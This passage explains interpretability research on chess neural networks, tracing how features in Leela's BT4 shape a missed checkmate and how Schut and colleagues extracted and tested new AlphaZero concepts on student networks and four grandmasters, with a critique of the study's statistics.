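Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, also scored features without knowing their type. On a 1-to-5 scale, they gave transcoder features 4.15 for consistency, attention features 3.73 and the network's ordinary MLP neurons 2.05. They also rated the features as more complex than the neurons, so the method didn't gain consistency just by finding simpler patterns.

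### Tracing a missed checkmate

Lin and colleagues then traced how features affect BT4's choice of move. They switched off one feature at a time, measured the effect on a move's probability and on later features, and drew a diagram connecting the most influential features. This method changes a single interpretable feature, whereas the activation patching in the previous section replaces all the activations for a square.

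In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 with check and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's control of h7 from d3. Cutting that link in all three lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting the features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%, but this result is harder to interpret because subtracting a feature twice replaces it with its opposite, which might disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the bishop.

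Another feature marks squares that Black's rook defends. It was correctly active on g7 but not on h7, which the rook on f7 doesn't defend. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.32%, and a feature for queen checks near the enemy king switched off. Whether BT4 attacks a square beside the king therefore depends partly on who defends that square.

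White's own pawn on g2 protects the queen on h3. Taking the pawn off the board raised the probability of checkmate to 91.7%. Leaving it there but switching off the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The close match is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn.

Lin and colleagues explain that the pawn leads the network to treat White's queen as safe, and so to favor forceful play less. As evidence, they report that switching off the pawn feature weakened a feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But steering against the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 for the pawn feature, so most of the pawn feature's effect must come through something other than the queen-exchange feature.

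The position is also unusual, because BT4 rarely fails to rank a mate in one first. Without any search, it solves 99.6% of Lichess's mate-in-one puzzles. The knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues used to explain patching is an example from more typical play. BT4's diagram for that move includes features for a rook attack on h4, where the mate will come, and a feature in layer 14 that carries this information back to g6.

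For BT4's two most likely moves, the sets of 100 most influential features overlap by 7.05% on average, or about 13 shared features. When the network is confident, the overlap drops to 1.63%, or about three features. Most of a move's most influential features therefore seem specific to that move. But the study traces only move choice, and a general measure of king safety could matter more to the value head.

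### Concepts from the lines AlphaZero rejected

The sparse features are mostly facts that a chess player would recognise. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead looked for ideas in AlphaZero that players might not know, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. A revised version appeared in *PNAS* in 2025.

They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which they represent by a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with one weight for each activation in a layer. The product $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. This is the same kind of weighted sum that a linear probe computes, but AlphaZero's own search replaces the labels that a probe is trained to predict.

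When AlphaZero chooses a move, its search tree contains the line it expects to follow and many lines it considers worse. If an idea motivates the chosen line, the idea should be more present in the positions of that line than in the positions of a rejected one. Schut and colleagues look for the vector with the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition:

$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \geq \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \leq T,\ j \leq \tilde{T}$$

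Here $\mathbf{z}^{+}_{t}$ denotes the network's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, which is $T$ moves long, and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_{t,j}$ denotes the corresponding activations for a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. The last branching point, $\tilde{T}$, is five moves before the end, so no rejected line is very short. Adding rejected lines from several branching points narrows down the possible vectors and makes finding an accidental pattern less likely.

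A vector of zeros would satisfy these inequalities with the smallest possible total weight, so the calculation has to require a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap is 1 and the layer has only two activations, (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the rejected one. The weights (0.5, 0) give the chosen line 1.5 and the rejected line 0.5, with a total weight of 0.5. Using only the second activation would take a weight of −1, which has a larger absolute value, so the calculation picks the first activation.

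Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The chosen line should then contain less of the concept, so the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them could be arbitrary.

Before searching for new concepts, Schut and colleagues tested the optimisation on known ones, including material and king safety. For these they used labelled positions instead of lines of play, so the constraints concern whether a concept is present in a single position. They report that the method finds good vectors from relatively few examples. This shows that the method can recover a known concept, but not that every vector it finds in unlabelled lines represents one.

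### Where to look for something new

The researchers chose layers by comparing positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. They ran 17,184 positions through the network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary.

| Layer | Rank, grandmasters' games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
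| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19, the end of the network's main body | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23, in the policy head | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games produce about 5% more directions at layer 19 than human games do, even though their inputs are no more varied. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games may contain concepts that human games lack. However, the network trained on games like these, so it may simply draw finer distinctions in familiar positions.

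The researchers searched layers 19 and 23. Layers 20 and 21 have the sizes one would expect in AlphaZero's value head, and the two sets of games hardly differ in those layers. If they are the value head's layers, the study's new concepts come from the shared part of the network and the policy head, and may have more to do with finding plans than with scoring positions.

To avoid elementary ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger version is expected to score 61% against the weaker one.

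### Teaching another network

Most of the resulting vectors describe a known idea or fit only a single position, so Schut and colleagues kept only those that another network could learn from.

For each concept they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector again separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of these prototypes. They trained it to copy the finished network's move probabilities on some of them, by minimising

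$$\sum_{i} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_i),\, \pi_{\text{student}}(x_i)\right)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical. They then tested the student on prototypes it had not seen.

As a control, a second student learned from random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any student would improve by copying a stronger player. The student that learned from the prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it reached a level that would have taken another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

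The student trained on prototypes also improved more than the other student on random positions. The prototypes must therefore teach something beyond one specific concept, perhaps because they are unusually instructive positions. In the examples in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the student is a checkpoint from 16,000 training steps. Kramnik found that a version trained for about that long still misjudged material, so an idea that helps such a student isn't necessarily new to a grandmaster.

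This stage eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. A second filter tested novelty by rebuilding each remaining vector from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, $\mathbf{u}^{a}$, and then from those in human games, $\mathbf{u}^{h}$:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}^{h}_i \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}^{a}_i \Big\rVert^2$$

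If the human directions leave an error of 0.40 and AlphaZero's leave 0.30, the score is 0.10. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions left a smaller error for every number of directions $k$ that the researchers tried. This filter removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of 1,000 original vectors would survive both filters.

The comparison favours AlphaZero somewhat, because the vectors came from its lines of play. It also measures what appears in human games rather than what people know, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely reach a position where it applies. Schut and colleagues admit that novelty is partly subjective and that any complex idea will resemble known ones once someone describes it in words.

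### Four world champions

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. The preprint names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. All four have held world titles, including the women's title (Hou) and the blitz title (Vachier-Lagrave).

In the study's first phase, each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without explanations or labels showing which puzzles belonged together. In the last phase, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

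| Grandmaster | Before | After | Printed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6% |

The last row is slightly inconsistent. Going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is an improvement of 9 percentage points, while the listed 6% would fit 7 of 16. In total, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

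Most of these gains could individually be luck. A player who has a 35% chance of solving each puzzle and learns nothing will typically score about 2.3 puzzles higher or lower on a second set of 12. Only the first grandmaster's gain is clearly larger than that, and a player who scores zero at first is likely to do better next time anyway. The combined gain of 11 puzzles is about 2.3 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though that possibility is not remote.

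Schut and colleagues also compare scores across the 13 concepts. Scores improved on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles and a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and with these counts of gains and losses the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. At 0.3, the average gain is still statistically significant, but measured much less precisely than reported.

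A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. The student networks were compared with one that learned from random positions, but no grandmaster saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the final test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was usually wrong, a strong player will start to look for an odd one, which would help with any of the concepts. Players may also have learned what kinds of moves AlphaZero generally plays. Kramnik, who had already worked on two studies of AlphaZero, probably knew this well beforehand.

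Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but argue that players at this level always look for hidden ideas and so are harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible, but the players missed three quarters of the first puzzles, so a hint could evidently still have helped them. The researchers also mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that players might overthink, and they say the sample is so small that the result is only a proof of concept. The abstract of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* calls the study "preliminary".

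A stricter study could give every player two sets of concepts, show AlphaZero's solutions for only one set, and test both. If scores rose equally on both sets, practice or a general change of approach would explain the gain. In the original study, each grandmaster saw different concepts, so that the few available hours covered as many as possible. This was sensible for finding out which concepts people can learn, but it makes the scores hard to compare.

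### A queen for a pawn on h6

One of the puzzles shows how AlphaZero weighs material against king safety. On move 9 the grandmaster made a natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 after Black attacks it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6.

Both routes lead to the same position with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is now on h6. Black castles, and a few moves later AlphaZero lets Black take its queen in return for a knight and a bishop. With the piece values from AlphaZero's own games, this exchange costs

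$$9.5 - 3.05 - 3.33 = 3.12$$

pawns, or 2.12 if one includes the pawn that the queen takes just before. AlphaZero doesn't win the material back immediately. It continues to develop its pieces.

According to Schut and colleagues, White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and White would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. The pawn's position probably matters because, in the final position, White's remaining bishop is on the long diagonal towards Black's king, and Black no longer has the bishop that could have guarded those squares. Whether giving up the queen is good therefore depends on a detail of the king's shelter, which a fixed value for a queen and a fixed bonus for a pawn on h7 could not capture.

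Because the two versions differ by a single pawn, they would also be a good test of whether the value head's evaluation, without search, favors White only when the pawn is on h6.

In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero, playing White, puts its own king at risk. The king stands on b1, and AlphaZero pushes the b-pawn in front of it to b4, where Black's queen captures it with check. The king moves into the corner, and White uses the open lines to gain the advantage. The grandmaster called the pawn push "not natural", and Schut and colleagues note that it goes against common principles about material and king safety. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

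One of these plans provokes a weakness near the enemy king, and the other opens up the player's own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the two have in common and that their descriptions may not capture it. They drew a graph connecting the new concepts with known ones, based on how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur together. It links this concept to Stockfish's term for space. The preprint's graph also includes a concept with a negative link to king safety, as one might expect of plans that accept some danger to a king in return for something else. But a link shows only that concepts go together in AlphaZero's activations, and a plan that exposes a king for unrelated reasons could produce the same link.
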